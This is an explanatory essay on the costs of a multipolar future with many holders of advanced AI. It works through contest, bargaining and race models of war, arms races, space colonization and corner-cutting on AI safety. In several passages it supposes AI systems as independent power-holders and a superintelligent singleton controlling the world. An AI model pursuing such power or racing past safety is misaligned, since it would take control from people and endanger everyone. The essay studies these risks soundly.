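# Conflict, competition and wasted resources as costs of a future with many holders of advanced AI

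## What the argument says and what counts as a loss

A *multipolar future* is a long-run future in which several or many holders keep independent power. A *holder* is any state, firm, group, person or AI system that controls advanced AI and answers to no higher power. Supporters argue that such a future protects many different values at once and avoids risking everything on one ruler. The main objection is that rivals waste what they share. They fight wars, build weapons against each other, multiply until there is little left per head, and may use up a good part of the resources of space in the rush to claim them. The protection is worth a small amount of waste, but not the loss of nearly everything, because little would then be left to protect.

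The alternative to a multipolar future is a *singleton*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can stop any threat to its own existence, internal or external, and effectively controls the main features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise stays nearly undetectable. Bostrom also counts a shared moral code, provided that its followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders, so that outsiders have reason to join. A singleton can contain any number of people and groups with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does. But a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if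 independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within reach.

The term is broad, which limits what the objection can establish. If rivalry would waste half of everything, that would be a reason to want some order at the top that could prevent the waste. It would not be a reason to want an emperor in particular, because a treaty that no signatory could break would do as well.

The breadth also blurs the boundary. Parties to an unbreakable treaty no longer quite count as holders, since the treaty binds them on whatever it covers. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, notes that the United States under the Articles of Confederation, between 1781 and 1789, is hard to classify as one state or several. Assadi names three conditions that could each stop competition from determining how the world develops: a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, and a strong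 advantage for defenders. A world government would be a singleton, as would sufficiently binding coordination. A strong advantage for defenders would instead leave the holders fully independent, and a holder that could defend itself easily could ignore what its neighbours were doing.

In the long run, most of what the holders would compete for lies beyond Earth. The *cosmic endowment* is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated that something leaving now at the speed of light could still reach about 20 billion galaxies, assuming that the expansion of space keeps accelerating as the standard cosmological model predicts. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, put the endowment at 10^18 to 10^20 reachable stars, enough for roughly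 10^35 human lives. Their estimate assumes that self-replicating probes can travel between galaxies at a meaningful fraction of the speed of light and that no other civilization is in the way. As far as anyone knows, the part of the endowment beyond the solar system is unclaimed.

### The case for many holders

The simplest argument for dividing power is that it works as insurance. Bostrom pointed out that when one state among many stagnates or adopts ruinous policies, other states can overtake it or intervene, some of its people can leave, and technology and better examples can filter in from abroad. These remedies disappear if the whole civilization has one government and that government goes bad. The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds ways a single controller might go bad even after a promising start. The controller could make permanent a set of values that much of the world rejects.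 Large institutions also tend to drift from their missions and stifle innovation, and when there is only one top position, the competition for it favours people willing to be ruthless.

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that most people would much rather have guaranteed power over their own life than a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90% chance of no power at all. Both options give the same amount of power on average, so the preference for certainty must come from diminishing returns, with most people valuing control over a stranger's life less than control over their own. Someone who valued ten times the power exactly ten times as much would be indifferent between the options, and even a little waste among rivals would make that person prefer the gamble. The insurance argument is therefore much stronger for values with diminishing returns.

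Bostrom is a source of the objection. He lists several problems that a world of independent powers may be unable to solve, including arms races, a wasteful race to colonize space, and evolutionary pressure towards outcomes that nobody wants. He thinks singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and that one is more likely than not to form eventually.

### Four channels of loss

War is the most obvious source of loss. It destroys things that either side would have liked to own, so a settlement that reflected the likely result of the fighting could usually have left both sides better off. Assadi gives the example of the First World War, in which the governments in Berlin, Vienna and St Petersburg expected a limited war like the one France and Prussia fought in 1870, and might have held back if they had foreseen a total one.

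An arms race uses up resources even without any fighting. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and never fired one at each other. Each country built its arsenal largely in response to the other's, and both could have put the materials and engineers to other uses. But some of those warheads may have deterred a war, in which case not all of the spending was waste.

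Population competition works more slowly. Farming fed more people per acre than hunting and gathering, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over land, and over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer. Yet early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than the foragers they replaced. Nobody chose this outcome, and Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen it if they could. Something similar could happen with digital minds that can copy themselves. If total wealth is limited and population is not, income per mind falls towards subsistence, and the kinds of mind that copy themselves most or work hardest become the majority. Bostrom and colleagues describe a related pressure on governments, in which a jurisdiction that protects its digital workers from mistreatment may lose business to one that does not.

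The last channel is a race to claim space, and Robin Hanson's 1998 paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons* is the best-known source of the worry. If two holders send ships to the same galaxy, each can arrive a little earlier by burning more of the resources it has already collected. If both do so, they arrive in the same order as before but with fewer resources left. The hurry is wasteful because only the rivalry requires it. According to Ord, the expansion of the universe removes only about one part in 5 billion of the reachable volume each year, or about three galaxies. A civilization that waited a million years would lose about 0.02% of the total. Without rivals, it could wait a year without losing out if the delay raised the speed of its ships, or its chance of surviving until launch, by one part in 5 billion. A holder with rivals cannot count on this, because another holder may take whatever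 it leaves unclaimed.

### When agreement can help

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, that discussions of this subject often treat two different problems as one.

Some competition leaves every participant worse off than an available alternative would. Carlsmith calls this a negative-sum dynamic, and his examples are the arms race and the race to colonize space. In an arms race, all the parties would prefer to have smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else. In principle, agreement can solve such problems because there is an outcome that every party prefers. In practice, one side may not trust the other to keep the deal later (a *commitment problem*), or the two sides may disagree about their relative strength because each has information that it cannot safely reveal. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will help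 holders of advanced AI overcome obstacles like these.

The other problem can arise even when nobody regrets the competition. It concerns what the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage because they can copy whatever strategy works for everyone else. For example, a utilitarian and an agent that wants only to make paperclips both need resources and can gather them in the same way. They differ only in what they eventually do with those resources. If competition works this way, agents with good values should be able to compete at least as well as agents with other values.

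Carlsmith's main example of how the assumption could fail is an agent with *locust-like values*, which wants to expand and consume as fast as possible and has no further use for what it takes. Such an agent might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. The paperclip maker wouldn't do that, because it wants the galaxy for paperclips, and it would gladly agree with the utilitarian that both should slow down. The locust-like agent has no reason to agree, because consuming the galaxy quickly is what it wants and slowing down would give it nothing in return.

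Agents with good values may also be at a disadvantage for more ordinary reasons. They may refuse to lie, have to protect fragile biological humans, or stop to reflect while others press ahead. The usual remedy is to prevent the agents that would outcompete them from being built or becoming powerful. The other holders could agree to do this, but they would have to impose the agreement on anyone who wanted to build such an agent. Carlsmith worries that this much control could lead to outcomes such as totalitarian rule and general stagnation, but he still concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of it.

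When an audience member pressed him on how general the problem was, Carlsmith conceded that the locust example is a bit of a cheat. He had picked an agent that values exactly what everyone else would negotiate away, and the process that produces real competitors may never produce one like it. He still takes the case seriously because he sees pressure in that direction. Agents that come to value growth for its own sake may gain an edge over agents that value it only as a means, and selection could then push a population part of the way toward the locust's values even if no full locust ever appears.

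Agreement could end most war and arms races. It mostly could not end population competition, since the holders that multiply fastest may be getting what they want. A race for space could be either kind, depending on who is in it. The difference also affects what counts as a loss. If every party would have preferred the alternative, we can call the result a waste without deciding whose values are right. But if one party is content, somebody has to judge the outcome, which may not be simple. Carlsmith notes that even a world of locusts would contain spaceships, great intelligence and perhaps consciousness, and might not be worthless.

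### Measuring the loss

Two figures measure the resources lost in a *contest*, a competition in which each side spends resources it cannot recover to raise its share of a prize or its chance of winning it. The *dissipation rate* is the total spending divided by the value of the prize. The *overall loss* is the fraction of all resources, those already held plus the prize, that the contest uses up.

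Suppose that two rivals hold 50 units each and that each spends 25 to split a prize of 100. Together they spend 50, which is half the value of the prize, so the dissipation rate is 50%. But the two of them started with 100 units between them and there were another 100 to win, so the contest used up 50 out of 200, an overall loss of 25%. If the rivals are richer or poorer and nothing else changes, the dissipation rate stays where it is and the overall loss moves:

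| Each rival holds | Each spends | Prize | Dissipation rate | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 100 | 50% | 33% |
| 50 | 25 | 100 | 50% | 25% |
| 450 | 25 | 100 | 50% | 5% |

In general, the fraction of all resources lost equals the dissipation rate multiplied by the prize's share of all resources. A report that rivals "dissipate half the prize" can therefore describe a disastrous loss or a negligible one, depending on how large that share is.

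Suppose the holders own one solar system between them and compete for the rest of the cosmic endowment, 10^18 similar systems. Even if they use up everything they own, the overall loss is only about one part in 10^18. For the loss to be large, they must use up each system they settle in order to reach the next, or the fighting must damage the systems they are competing for or leave nobody alive to use them.

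Some conflicts have no separate prize, so the loss is measured as a share of the contestants' own resources. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer 1995), each contestant divides its effort between producing with the resources it has and fighting to seize or defend resources. If two holders have 100 units each, and each puts 10 into weapons that cancel out, they lose 10% of their combined resources.

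The value of a prize is not enough to predict how much rivals will spend on it. Dickson et al. (2022) note in *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests* that lobbyists often spend far less than the favours they seek are worth, while people in laboratory contests often overspend. Neither the prize's worth to rivals nor their spending on it measures how much value is lost overall. Somebody who mainly wants a good life for a few billion people might care little about losing half the galaxies, and moral trade, in which parties with different moral views make exchanges that each considers an improvement, could raise the value of whatever remains.

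Formal models and experiments provide evidence about how much rivals spend and when they manage to stop, and past wars and resource races provide a check on that evidence. Digital populations and space settlement have no such record, so the evidence about them comes from selection models and physical calculations. Arguments about value and trade bear on how much a given loss of resources matters.

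## Contest models of how much rivals spend on a shared prize

The standard way to predict how much rivals will waste on a prize comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who began in 1967 with companies that lobby governments for monopolies and other favours. Economists have since applied the same mathematics to lawsuits, election campaigns and wars, and Corchón's *The theory of contests* surveys the results. The predicted waste ranges from nothing to nearly everything, depending on several features of the contest. For a race into space, the most important feature is probably how much the rivals can spend before the prize has an owner.

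### Tullock's contest

Suppose that n rivals compete for a prize worth V. Each rival i chooses an amount x_i to spend, and nobody gets any spending back. Rival i then receives this share of the prize:

x_i^r / (x_1^r + x_2^r + … + x_n^r)

Economists call this formula a success function. A rival that is indifferent to risk doesn't care whether the formula gives a share of the prize or a chance of winning all of it. The number r measures how decisive spending is. At r = 0, spending has no effect. At r = 1, a rival's share of the prize equals its share of the total spending, as in a raffle where each unit buys one ticket. As r rises, a small lead in spending brings a larger advantage.

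A rival's net gain is its share of V minus x_i, so it keeps spending until one more unit would bring in exactly one unit's worth of prize. If S stands for the sum in the denominator, this first-order condition is:

V × r × x_i^(r−1) × (S − x_i^r) / S² = 1

Identical rivals all spend the same amount x, which makes S equal to n times x^r, and the condition simplifies to:

x = r(n − 1)V / n²

Multiplying by n gives total spending, which is r(n − 1)/n of the prize.

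The earlier example of two rivals who each spend 25 on a prize of 100 is this equilibrium with r = 1. Suppose each has spent only 20. A rival that raises its spending to 21 increases its share from 50% to 51.2%, which is worth 1.2 and costs 1, so both have a reason to spend more. At 25 each, another unit would bring in only 0.98, so neither spends more. Each gets half the prize, as it would have if neither had spent anything.

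With r = 1, the results for larger numbers of rivals are as follows, all as percentages of the prize:

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Each rival's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 9% | 90% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 99% | 0.01% |

Each rival spends less as the number of rivals grows, but together they spend more. Most of the increase occurs as the number goes from two to ten. The number of rivals may depend on the prize, since anyone who could earn more by producing something has no reason to enter. With r = 1, each entrant's net gain is V/n². If the prize is worth 100 times what an entrant could earn elsewhere, ten will enter, and together they will spend 90% of its value.

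The formula for total spending holds only when r is at most n/(n − 1). Above that limit, it would have each rival spend more than it expects to win, so a rival would do better to spend nothing. For two rivals the limit is r = 2, where total spending equals the whole prize. For 100 rivals it is only about 1.01.

### What raises or lowers spending

*Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) says that when r is high, luck plays little part in who wins, so an extra weapon improves the odds more. *Anarchy* (Skaperdas, 2005) suggests that r was higher for the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War than for the feudal levies of medieval Europe. Within the range where the formula works, spending is proportional to r, so two rivals who would together spend half the prize at r = 1 would spend a quarter of it at r = 0.5.

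According to *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), rivals together spend the whole value of the prize in every case when r is 2 or more. As r goes to infinity, the contest becomes an *all-pay auction*, in which the highest bidder takes the prize and everyone loses their bid. A race for a star system might resemble one if the first ship to arrive took everything and the holder that spent most always arrived first.

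*The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) shows that bidders have to be unpredictable, because a rival who knew a bid in advance could go slightly higher. With two equal bidders and a prize of 100, each picks an amount at random between 0 and 100. Together they might spend 10 on one occasion and 190 on another, but they spend 100 on average, so neither expects to gain anything. Extra bidders don't raise that average, because two already spend the prize's full value.

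Inequality between the rivals usually lowers total spending. Suppose one bidder in the auction values the prize at 100 and the other at 50. The weaker bidder will never bid above 50, so the stronger one doesn't need to either. Average total spending falls to 37.5, and the stronger bidder gains 50 on average. Tullock's contest with r = 1 gives a similar total, about 33. Some rivals may also drop out. In Corchón's formulas, if two rivals are equally efficient and a third has to pay at least twice as much for the same effort, the third spends nothing.

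An advantage that has nothing to do with spending has the same effect. Suppose two sides with equal budgets fight over a place that one of them already occupies, and the occupier would win 90% of the time if they spent the same amount. With r = 1, each side spends 9% of the place's value, for a total of 18%, compared with a total of 50% if neither had an advantage. They spend less because extra effort is worth less to both when the result is already fairly certain.

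A strong rival may prefer the contest to an agreement to split the prize equally. With two rivals and r = 1, one that values the prize more than about 2.4 times as highly as the other gains more from competing than from receiving half the prize for free. It might still accept an agreement that gave it a larger share.

These results all depend on Tullock's success function, which economists use partly because it is easy to work with. It also makes peace impossible. If neither side spends anything, either of them can take the entire prize by spending a penny. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, traced this to the fact that the outcome depends on the *ratio* of the two sides' spending. He proposed an alternative in which it depends on the *difference*, so that side 1's share is:

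1 / (1 + e^(k(x_2 − x_1)))

Here k measures how much each unit of difference in spending matters. A side that spends nothing still keeps something, which seems realistic where losers have places to hide or victors get tired. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, k is 0.04 and the prize is worth 100 to both sides. The first unit of spending would gain a side no more than it cost, so neither side spends anything and each gets 50. In another, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it more spends about 66, while the other spends nothing and still keeps about 7% of the prize.

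Peace of this kind is less likely when the prize is large. The first unit of spending is worth k times V divided by 4, so with k at 0.04, any prize above 100 gives both sides a reason to start spending. For peace to hold between holders competing over galaxies, each unit spent would have to make almost no difference to the odds of winning. Nobody knows which success function is closer to the truth. When they wrote, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of a success function for armed conflict.

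Tullock's contest also assumes that every unit of effort costs the same, so the dissipation rate doesn't depend on the size of the prize. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) instead assumes that cost rises with the square of effort, and the dissipation rate then grows in proportion to the prize.

### Fighting over what the rivals produce

The prize in Tullock's contest is separate from what the rivals already own, whereas in Hirshleifer's model of anarchy they fight over their own output. Garfinkel and Skaperdas set out a simple version with two equal holders. The goods they make go into a common pool, which is divided according to Tullock's success function. Making another weapon increases a holder's share but shrinks the pool, because it uses resources that could have made goods. The two effects balance when each holder puts r/(r + 1) of its resources into weapons, which is a third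 at r = 0.5 and a half at r = 1. Since both holders arm equally, their shares stay equal, and at r = 1 half of all resources are wasted even without any fighting.

More holders make this much worse. *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* (Hausken, 2005) compares the two kinds of contest as the number of rivals grows. With a fixed prize, each newcomer leaves less for everyone else to win, so each rival spends less. When the rivals fight over their output, each newcomer also adds goods worth seizing, so each holder spends more on weapons. At r = 1, n equal holders put (n − 1)/n of their resources into weapons, which is 90% with ten holders and 99% with 100. These percentages match those in the table above, but here they are shares of everything the holders have.

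This result requires that rivals can seize anything a holder produces. If that were true of a multipolar future, the objection to many holders would be close to decisive. But most states in peacetime spend only a few percent of their output on their armed forces, probably in part because a neighbour cannot easily seize most of what they produce. Models of this kind are therefore better at showing why secure possession matters than at predicting what holders would spend.

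They also show that a contest can move resources to less productive holders. A productive holder gives up more goods for each weapon it builds, so it builds fewer. If two holders have equal resources but one is four times as productive as the other, and r = 1, the less productive holder builds twice as many weapons and takes two thirds of the pool. Skaperdas connects this with the repeated conquest of richer, settled states by peoples from Central Asia, but warns that higher productivity does not always mean less power. He also cites work by the economist Gonzalez in which a country turns down a better technology, even though it is free, because adopting it would leave the country with a smaller share. Military budgets would not include the output lost in that way.

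### Wei Dai's two galaxies

The computer engineer Wei Dai used Tullock's contest for a deliberately simple model of a race into space. Two holders each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each chooses how much of its own half to use up in the attempt, and its share of the second galaxy equals its share of the total effort. If holder A uses up c_A and holder B uses up c_B, A finishes with:

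(0.5 − c_A) + c_A / (c_A + c_B)

The first part is what A has left at home and the second is what it wins. A gains from extra effort until c_B / (c_A + c_B)² falls to 1. Since the holders are identical, c_A equals c_B, and both are 0.25. Both holders use up half of what they own, divide the second galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 of a galaxy. In the terms defined earlier, the dissipation rate is 50%, and the overall loss is 25% because 1.5 of the original two galaxies are left.

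Dai's result depends on there being two holders and on the prize being the same size as what they already own. To show how much each condition matters, this reference changes them one at a time. These extensions are illustrations and are not part of Dai's model.

Suppose that n holders each own an equal part of the first galaxy. Each then uses up (n − 1)/n² of that galaxy, which is less than the 1/n it owns. Together they use up (n − 1)/n of the first galaxy, or (n − 1)/(2n) of the two galaxies combined. This overall loss is 25% with two holders, 45% with ten and 49.5% with 100, and it approaches one half as the number grows. Going from two holders to many can therefore almost double the loss in Dai's model.

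Changing the size of the prize has a much larger effect. Let there be K unclaimed galaxies instead of one, and go back to two holders. A larger prize makes each holder want to spend more, and by K = 2 each wants to burn everything it owns. Beyond that point they would like to spend still more, but they have nothing left to spend. Borrowing wouldn't help, since they could borrow only from each other and together they own one galaxy. They use up that galaxy and nothing else, and the overall loss is 1/(1 + K):

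| Unclaimed galaxies | Galaxies burned | Dissipation rate | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With more than two holders, the budgets run out slightly sooner. But the holders cannot spend more than the galaxy they start with, no matter how many there are or how decisive their spending is.

The loss therefore depends mainly on how much the rivals can spend before the claims are settled. The danger is still that holders might burn each new galaxy to reach the next. The prize at each stage may then be about as large as what the rivals can spend, and every stage could look like Dai's original model. That depends on the physics of long-distance travel, especially on whether burning more fuel keeps increasing a holder's share. A ship already close to the speed of light can gain little more speed by burning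 more fuel.

### Changing the other assumptions

*On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) analyses rivals who fight a series of battles, with the prize going to whoever wins the series. Their expected total spending is always less than the value of the prize. The upper limit on that spending approaches the prize's full value as the smallest number of battles in which one side could win the series rises. A rival that has fallen behind has less reason to keep spending, which holds the total down. Many rounds alone therefore don't make the waste exceed the prize; that would require the winnings from one round to fund the next.

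The models also count everything that rivals spend as waste. That is reasonable for bribes and for weapons that cancel out, but less so for research. Corchón points out that someone concerned with the general good would stop many contests for monopoly rights, but might subsidize a contest for a patent. A race to settle space would probably include both wasteful and useful spending. Better engines and telescopes would still be useful after the race ended, but fuel burned only to overtake another holder would be wasted. Rivals have a reason to spend more if their effort makes the prize more valuable, so high spending in such a race would not be good evidence of high waste.

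Contest models also assume that the rivals cannot make a deal, a question that models of bargaining address. Even rivals who agree not to fight may still put much of their resources into weapons. Garfinkel and Skaperdas consider holders who first build weapons and then negotiate, with each side's share depending on its chance of winning a war. Suppose that two holders have 100 units each, that r = 1, and that a war would destroy a fifth of all the goods. Each puts 50 units into weapons and 50 into goods. They settle, because a war would leave only 80 of the 100 units of goods. But they have already put 100 of their original 200 units into weapons, because each needed them to get a good settlement. Other ways of dividing the goods can reduce arming, particularly if they give less weight to who would win.

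In the same example, the chance that war will destroy part of the pool does not discourage the holders from arming. It reduces what they can win with each weapon and what they give up to build it by the same proportion, so they build as many as before. A war would then leave them with 80 of their 200 units, an overall loss of 60%.

Destruction matters even more in a race for a large prize, because the holders' budgets don't limit it. In the illustration with 1,000 unclaimed galaxies, the holders can lose at most 0.1% of the total by spending. If the fighting also ruined a tenth of those galaxies, the loss would be about 10%.

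## Bargaining and race models of when rivals can agree to stop

Rivals gain the most from a deal when fighting would ruin what they are fighting over. The political scientist James Fearon based *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) on this point. Suppose two sides dispute something worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 0.1 in the fighting, whoever won. Fighting is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each side, so any split that gives each between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than war.

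If side A would win with probability p and the costs of war are c_A and c_B, both sides prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of this range is c_A + c_B, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a settlement. This is true even when one side is much stronger. A side that would win 90% of the time can demand about 90% of the prize, but it still does better by settling for that share than by fighting.

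Fearon asked why wars happen despite their costs. Some leaders miscalculate, and some leave others to bear the costs. But Fearon looked for explanations that would hold even for rational leaders who bear the costs themselves, and found three: private information, commitment problems and stakes that can't be divided. Advanced AI might prevent many miscalculations and still leave all three in place.

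### Private information

Suppose A is either weak, with a 50% chance of winning a war, or strong, with an 80% chance. A knows which, while B thinks the two equally likely. If war costs each side 0.1, as before, a weak A would accept 0.4 and a strong A would hold out for 0.7. If B offers 0.7, it keeps 0.3 for certain. If B offers 0.4, it keeps 0.6 half the time and otherwise fights a strong A, with an expected payoff of only 0.1. The low offer is worth 0.35 on average, so B makes it and accepts an even chance of war. A strong A cannot prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak A would say the same thing. The strong A could display its weapons, but that might show B how to counter them.

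Advanced AI could make it easier for rivals to prove their strength. The two sides could let an AI inspector examine one side's weapons and report only that side's chance of winning, then erase the inspector. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, and that may be the main difficulty.

On the other hand, satellites can photograph a missile base but not a better algorithm. People may not know what a new AI system can do in a war until somebody uses it in one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that a race gives competitors a reason to be secretive, because rivals can copy any research idea they learn about.

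### Commitment problems

A deal can also fail because one side will later be able to gain by breaking it. Suppose that a war would cost each side 0.1 of the value of what is at stake. B has an even chance of winning today, but A is about to finish an AI system that will cut B's chance to 10%. A war today is worth 0.4 to B. If B waits, A can reopen any bargain from its stronger position and would concede at most 0.2 to avoid a war. B therefore does better by attacking now, although both sides would prefer a permanent even split. With these costs, B attacks whenever its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 20 percentage points.

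A first-strike advantage has a similar effect. If the attacker wins 70% of the time, each side can get 0.6 by attacking, and no division of a prize worth 1 gives both sides 0.6.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI could create both situations. They see a danger of preventive war if states believe that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of thinking, would let its owner dominate everyone else. The danger is greatest when the likely winner cannot credibly promise not to dominate the others. AI might also make a first strike look safer, because it could locate an enemy's nuclear submarines and autonomous weapons could disable the enemy's command systems.

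But they doubt that the first state to build AGI would dominate the rest. A rival slightly behind might still be able to defend itself, and it could keep the gap small by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging the leader's data centres. That would reduce the shift in power, though sabotage could itself start a war.

One hope is that software could make promises binding. Holders might jointly build AI systems that enforced a treaty and that no party could alter, or inspect each other's systems to confirm that they would keep an agreement. Such a promise would hold even after the balance of power changed. However, the code would bind only the machines that ran it, so the parties would also need to know that nobody had hidden other machines. And they would have to finish the code before the balance of power shifted.

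### Indivisible stakes

If half a throne is worth nothing to either of two claimants, no split between 0.4 and 0.6 is usable. They could still toss a coin, which is worth 0.5 to each on average, more than the 0.4 from fighting, or one could buy the other out. Fearon gave indivisible stakes less weight as an explanation for war for this reason. But the loser of the toss would have nothing and could get 0.4 by going to war, which makes the dispute a commitment problem. Binding code might solve it by handing over the prize before the loser could react.

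Most of the cosmic endowment is easy to divide, since there are billions of galaxies, but control of the most powerful AI is hard to divide if having sole control brings power over everyone else. Some values are also hard to satisfy with only a share of the resources. A holder who is outraged by a practice wherever it occurs won't be content with banning it in half the galaxies, and no payment will buy off a holder who only wants to spread and consume as much as possible.

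### The strategy-stealing assumption and the button game

When rivals do settle, the terms may favour whoever is more willing to risk disaster. This is a problem for Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with good values can copy whatever works for everyone else. The name comes from a proof that the second player in certain symmetrical board games cannot have a sure way to win, because the first player could use it too. If the assumption held, people with good values who started with 99% of all resources would end up with about 99% of the influence over the long-run future.

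Christiano listed many ways the assumption could fail. For example, people may not understand a complicated strategy well enough to copy it, or may not care enough about the distant future to try. Wei Dai, whose two-galaxy model appeared above, focused on a different weakness. Copying guarantees a proportional share only when the total is fixed, so that one side's gain is always the other's loss, and the total is not fixed if the sides can destroy things.

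Dai's illustration is a game with a button. At most one of two players can win, and the outcomes have these values:

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and can press the button, pass or surrender. If A presses, there is a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. If A surrenders, B wins. If A passes, B has the same three options, with a 60% chance of winning if it presses. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

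If A passes, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing, so B will press. A can foresee this, so it expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing. It would get 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing first and 2 from surrendering. A therefore surrenders, and B wins without either side pressing the button.

Nothing is destroyed and no other outcome would be better for both players, so the loss is zero by the measures of waste used so far. Yet A would have got 2.5 on average if both had passed, and it gives way only because B is willing to run a 40% risk of ruin. A cannot credibly make the same threat, because if it had the last move, it would get 2.5 on average from passing and only 1.8 from pressing. A threat aimed at another party's moral values could extract concessions in the same way.

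The peaceful ending depends on the details. A surrenders only because B's victory is worth more than 60% as much to it as its own. If it were worth 1.5 instead of 2, A would press the button itself. Destruction also becomes possible if B moves first. B then expects A to pass, which would leave B with 1.5, so it presses for 1.8 before A has any chance to surrender. (These variations are not part of Dai's game.)

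Some AI safety researchers defend strategy-stealing as an approximation. They argue that once people can reliably control their AI systems, those who care mainly about long-run resources will be competing for a nearly fixed total. That seems reasonable if war could destroy only a small part of the total. Dai replies that the possibility of a very destructive war changes what each side can demand, even if the war never happens.

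### Models of the race to build advanced AI

Rivals developing AI may each skimp on safety in order to finish first, risking a disaster that would hit all of them. An early and influential model of this is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how careful to be. Care slows a team down, the fastest team wins, and the less careful the winner was, the greater the chance of disaster. Extra teams and hostility between them make disaster more likely. So does knowing how well the others are doing, because teams that find themselves level have a strong reason to cut corners. In this model, losing can be as bad for a team as the disaster itself, but no worse.

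People who think a race is inevitable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the standard payoffs: 3 each if both sides hold back, 2 each if both race, and 4 for a side that races alone while the other gets 0. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. They argue that the dangers of a race should lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, but that alone doesn't change anyone's best choice, because a side facing a racing rival still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing stops being the best reply to a racing rival only if a shared disaster is worse than letting the rival win.

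Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for that possibility. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses develops its system with complete safety and may still win. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it does, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs both states C. State i's expected payoff is:

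P(i wins) × [s_i − (1 − s_i)C] + P(i loses) × [s_j(1 − W) − (1 − s_j)C]

Here s is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. The chance of winning follows a version of Hirshleifer's difference formula, in which a number σ measures uncertainty. The larger σ is, the less a lead matters. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

| W | σ | Pausing is the best reply to a pause if C exceeds | Pausing is the best reply to racing if C exceeds |
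|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. If it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause. Between those two thresholds, each state prefers to do what the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. A smaller prize for the winner or more uncertainty makes pausing easier to sustain.

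In an unequal race, one state can pause while the other races. Suppose one state in the top row's example has a lead of 0.2, so it would win 88% of the time if both paused, and C is 2. The leader pauses whatever the other state does. The laggard races, because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. As in the button game, the careful side loses ground to the reckless one, but here there is also a 6% chance of catastrophe.

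The states in this model choose once and cannot react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, instead model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

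Two firms' profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) if both race than if both keep pace with safety. If the risk of disaster is lower than that, they race, and no threat or promise can sustain a permanent slowdown. A firm that slows down alone gives up more profit growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps racing. Endless racing by both firms is an equilibrium unless the risk exceeds this higher figure. Between the two figures, restraint by both can also be an equilibrium, because each firm expects that if it starts racing, the other will too.

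With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Suppose the risk is 0.9 and future profits are discounted at a rate of 3. Two firms that start level, with capabilities just matching safety, are worth 0.4 each if they keep pace with safety and about 0.34 each if they race. Racing lowers their value by 14%, yet neither can gain by stopping alone.

The firms in this model care only about their own profits. A risk they accept could be far too large for everyone else, since the public might lose much more in a disaster than the firms would lose in future earnings. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the public's losses.

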